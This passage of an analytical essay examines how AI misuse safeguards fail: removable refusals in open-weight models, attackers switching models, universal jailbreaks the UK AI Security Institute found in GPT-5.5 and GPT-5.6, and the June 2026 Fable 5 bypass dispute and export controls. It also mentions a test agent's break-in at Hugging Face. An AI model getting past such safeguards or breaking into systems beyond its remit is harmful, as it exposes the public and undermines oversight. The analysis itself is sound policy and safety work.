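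Downloaded copies of a model are harder to protect. Steph Guerra of RAND, whose team found that refusals are cheap to remove, says safeguards would ideally survive tampering, but she thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve that. This is a technical limit, because no developer has a reliable method that others have neglected to use.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by removing dangerous documents from the training data. The model then never learns their contents, so an attacker who strips out its refusals finds less to extract. To teach the model the missing material, the attacker would already need to have it. But a model that can search the web might find some of it, and a filter that removes too much virology would also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. Developers can't restore the missing knowledge for approved users just by changing a threshold.

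The UK AI Security Institute reported early evidence that filtering can remove harmful abilities and keep benign ones, but said it was unclear how precise and effective filtering would be in practice. Gleave is more confident. He says that independent researchers, the Institute and work sponsored by Anthropic have validated the method, and that OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. He thinks it hasn't become standard because companies don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of building a model.

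Experiments need not be very expensive. Gleave estimates that FAR.AI could train a close copy of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model for about $100,000 and a 120-billion-parameter model for about $2 million. If a non-profit can afford this, cost is a poor excuse for a large developer that hasn't tested the method. However, a result on a small model may not carry over to the largest ones.

A developer that releases a model's weights knows beforehand that users will be able to remove the refusals and that it can't recall the model. If someone later gets help with a weapon from a copy whose refusals were removed, the lack of a technique for preventing their removal explains why the safeguard failed, but the developer also chose to release a model that depended on that safeguard.

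The decision can still be defensible. Guerra calls open-weight models a central part of the AI ecosystem because they support open research and let organisations run their own systems without depending on another company. They can also help defenders. Gleave says that when OpenAI investigated a break-in by one of its test agents at the software platform Hugging Face, it had to use an open-weight model because hosted ones refused to help with the analysis. Whether such benefits justify the risk depends on how dangerous the model is and how much one values openness, so two developers who both abhor biological weapons could make opposite decisions.

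### Competition and attackers who switch models

An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so the protection the public gets from one company's safeguards depends on everyone else's. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of getting prohibited help from model *i*, and the chances are independent, an attacker who tries *k* models succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

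Suppose, with invented numbers, that two well-defended models each have a *p* of 2 per cent and two weak ones each have a *p* of 50 per cent:

| Change | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| One strong developer halves its *p* to 1% | 75.7% |
| One weak developer lowers its *p* to 2% | 52.9% |
| Both weak developers lower theirs to 2% | 7.8% |

The strong developer's improvement barely helps the public while the weak models remain available. A weak developer's improvement helps much more, but most of the benefit comes only when the other weak developer improves too. Yet each developer pays for all of its own safeguards, in engineers' time and extra computing, and annoys its own customers with false refusals. A company that thinks only about cost can reasonably wait for the others to act first.

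This kind of switching already happens. The operator of the covert platform that Anthropic banned used other companies' models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

The industry's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks could weaken the incentive further. It measures a jailbreak against existing tools, which, as Tom's Hardware points out, include other language models with fewer safeguards. A company's own jailbreaks therefore look less serious if a competitor's model is badly protected.

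A company still has an incentive to prevent jailbreaks even if a competitor's model would give an attacker the same help, because it would face lawsuits and public anger if its own model were used. If the best-defended model is also the most capable, an attacker who has to settle for a weaker one gets worse help. Some people will give up after a refusal, and others will attract attention while they look for a model that is easier to jailbreak.

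Delaying attackers also has some value, even if they eventually find another source. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a given capability becomes cheaper to build over time, so developers can't keep good defenses on every model that has it. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give governments and health authorities time to prepare before the same help is widely available.

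If every American developer adopts the best existing safeguards, Gleave expects the remaining risk to move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. A determined attacker could then download one of those models even if American companies did everything FAR.AI asks of them.

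## Whether agreement makes a prohibition easier to enforce

Premise 4 of the numbered argument is that if a failure persists where everyone agrees, disagreement doesn't cause it. Nobody can make people disagree about biological weapons to test this directly, so the nearest substitute is to compare different prohibitions. If agreement makes no difference to enforcement, requests that everyone wants blocked should be about as easy to jailbreak as requests whose limits people dispute, provided the developer defends against both equally well.

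### Biology compared with other kinds of harm

Davies's team needed five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm, so differences between models or developers can't explain the thirtyfold gap. The quick jailbreaks probably produced useful answers, because the UK AI Security Institute's published comparison of categories counted only attacks that drew accurate ones.

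This is weaker evidence that agreement helps than it looks, because the company had invested far more in its biology safeguards. The Institute also doesn't list the other categories, and some may be as undisputed as biological weapons. Agreement also can't explain why Gemini's filters blocked undisguised requests about biological weapons but not nuclear ones, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help with either.

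### Why biology is better defended

Agreement may attract investment in safeguards. A company that blocks help with biological weapons offends almost nobody, and its engineers can work on a rule that won't change after the next public argument. The Institute notes that developers design some monitors for only one category of misuse, which leaves other categories much more exposed. If investment is the explanation, agreement helps indirectly, and a company could protect a disputed category equally well by spending the same amount. But the Gemini example shows that agreement isn't enough to attract the money, and fear of a pandemic may matter more.

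Even if nobody disagrees about either prohibition, biology may also be easier to defend than computer security because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask the dangerous questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will tolerate 10,000 false refusals a day in each subject, and that it receives 100,000 legitimate requests a day that touch on dangerous biology and 5 million that touch on computer security. It can then refuse 10 per cent of the legitimate requests in biology but only 0.2 per cent in security. With classifiers as good as the original one in the earlier bell-curve example (*d* = 3), it would miss about 4 per cent of harmful biology requests and about 45 per cent of harmful security requests.

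The remaining explanation is that harmful requests are easier to recognise in some subjects than in others. OpenAI uses the same monitor design for biology and cybersecurity, but its GPT-5.6 monitors caught 80.6 per cent of a hard set of cybersecurity cases, compared with 94.8 per cent in biology. However, the two sets contain different cases, and the cybersecurity ones may have been harder.

The Institute's times can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three probably favour the defender in biology. A better experiment would defend two categories with the same budget and the same limit on false refusals, then measure how long attackers take to break each. Even then, the effect of agreement would be hard to isolate, because people tend to agree about rules that barely inconvenience them. A ban on helping with nerve gas inconveniences very few people, whereas a ban on helping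 to find software flaws would inconvenience a whole profession. The small number of legitimate uses may therefore explain both why people agree about a prohibition and why it is easier to enforce.

### Cybersecurity as a disputed line

Almost everyone agrees that AI models shouldn't help criminals break into hospitals. They disagree about what the rule should be, because defenders and attackers both have to find software flaws before they can fix or exploit them. OpenAI allows or forbids the same activity depending on its scale and who is doing it. Ordinary users can look for vulnerabilities in code but can't run long automated searches for them, and only vetted professionals can use some of the riskier abilities.

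Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
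| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. The line between the two middle categories, high-risk and low-risk, also depends on other companies' products. Once widely available models can find a certain flaw, looking for it becomes low-risk, even though neither Fable 5 nor anyone's values have changed.

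Attackers can get past safeguards even when everyone agrees that a request is malicious. In its safety document for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. It succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

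Six hours is close to the seven the Institute needed for biology on the better defended of the two systems it tested earlier. The systems and dates differ, so the times aren't directly comparable, but safeguards on a disputed subject can evidently last longer than ten minutes. In biology, expert testers also got past GPT-5.5's own refusals, though OpenAI says its monitor identified the important jailbreaks. That doesn't show that biology was better protected, because OpenAI also says it blocked every severe cybersecurity jailbreak verified in a separate round of outside testing.

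The Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests. They let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill on public benchmarks. The testers had the same view of the monitor as OpenAI's private red teams, and the exact wording of its policy. The jailbreaks often took them hours, and a criminal without that view or wording would presumably need longer. By launch, OpenAI had worked to fix each jailbreak the Institute had reported, but the Institute expects to find similar ones.

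OpenAI had classed the GPT-5.5 test requests as malicious, so disagreement about what to prohibit can't directly explain why the safeguards failed on them. Such disagreement could still have contributed indirectly by making OpenAI reluctant to block more requests.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a safeguard had failed. Anthropic said that neither the government nor Fable 5's other testers had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before the release on 9 June. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

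Within about two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

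According to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand, that Anthropic apply for a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or any "foreign person" anywhere. US export law treats giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

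Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that recalling a model for such a reason would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the code that exploited one of them.

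Several outsiders agreed. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the supposed jailbreak amounted to the request "fix this code" and that there was no jailbreak. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

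### The government's case

The government explained its order poorly in public. Just Security, a site that covers national security law, noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it. Readers have to piece together most of the government's case from a leaked letter, unnamed officials and posts by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

Lutnick wrote in his letter, which Reuters saw, that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. This fear didn't depend entirely on Amazon's discovery. The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source quoted by Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency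 had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of 111 they had approved for Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, and a source close to the company said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

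Officials also thought the bypass was much more serious than Anthropic did. Drawing on their account, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. According to a summary in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* quotes Sacks, who found it hard to understand how anyone could call "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" anything but serious.

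In response to the objection that the same standard would halt every release, an official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. So the standard was meant only for models at or above that level.

The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. But Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) quotes Sacks introducing his account as "what I believe to be true" after conversations with others, so some of it is probably second-hand. A source close to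 Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything. The blogger thezvi nevertheless thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest on-the-record defence of the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Other departments hadn't reviewed the decision, and he said the law didn't require them to. It is less clear whether the law allowed the order at all, since export control experts told Reuters that the regulations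 don't cover remote access to a model, which is how Anthropic's customers use it.

The government's best argument concerns what the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards might lead to, whether or not Amazon's results were dangerous in themselves. Only those safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release. If friendly researchers got through in two days, a hostile intelligence service might get further and would tell nobody. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only what the bypass had produced so far.

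But a bypass that reaches only borderline behaviour is weak evidence about how well the safeguards block the behaviour they mainly exist to prevent. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only borderline behaviour, which Anthropic blocks as a precaution, and unlocked none of the abilities unique to Mythos. CAISI, which Kessler named as the source of the government's assessments, reportedly praised both the original and the later safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bypass had opened up everything.

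On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new, stricter classifier. Even the classifier's success rate of over 99 per cent against Amazon's technique is open to dispute, because each blocked attempt is a success if the bypass really did unlock a weapon, but many are false refusals if it only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work.

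### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After the suspension Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, written with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer adds up scores for the four factors described earlier:

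- **Capability gain beyond existing tools:** the top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and a zero ends the scoring at CJS-0.
- **Breadth:** a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** a technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
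- **Discoverability:** a technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The total sets a minimum rating. Reviewers can't go below it, but they can raise the rating, for example if a narrow jailbreak exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't fix the weakness soon.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, even though the model would do the same thing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

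The scale also shows where the two sides disagreed about Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing that weaker models didn't, so it would presumably score zero for capability gain and the other three factors wouldn't matter. An official who believed the technique opened up Mythos's full abilities would give it the top score. Trying the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do could settle most of this disagreement.

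No test can show whether a jailbreak should be judged by what it has produced or by what a more skilled user might produce with it. Anthropic's draft leans towards the first standard, which favoured the company in June. A government that fears a single disastrous attack may prefer the second. The scale also doesn't set the level at which a government may withdraw a product, so a company and a regulator could agree on a rating of CJS-2 and still disagree about whether it justifies withdrawal.

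### Disputes over what counts as a failure

Disagreement about a prohibition creates a problem separate from the difficulty of preventing jailbreaks. Engineers may not know how to stop a model from giving forbidden help, and when people also dispute what the rule forbids, they can disagree about whether a particular output means the safeguard failed. A better classifier helps prevent jailbreaks, but someone still has to tell its designers what to block.

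The second problem also has practical consequences. For more than two weeks Anthropic's technical staff had to negotiate with officials about a bypass that the company considered minor, and customers uninvolved in the dispute lost access to both models. Developers and testers need to agree on what counts as a success before they can measure whether a safeguard is improving.

Agreement on a prohibition's aim makes arguments over what to block less likely when a request is blatantly harmful, though people can still disagree about dual-use biology. When the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack got answers to harmful biology questions past Anthropic's classifiers, the company added countermeasures, and no public dispute followed about whether the answers should have been blocked.

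The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show how difficult a prohibition can remain to enforce after such an agreement. OpenAI and the Institute both treated the GPT-5.5 attack as a failure, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. Less than three months later, the Institute was finding new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.
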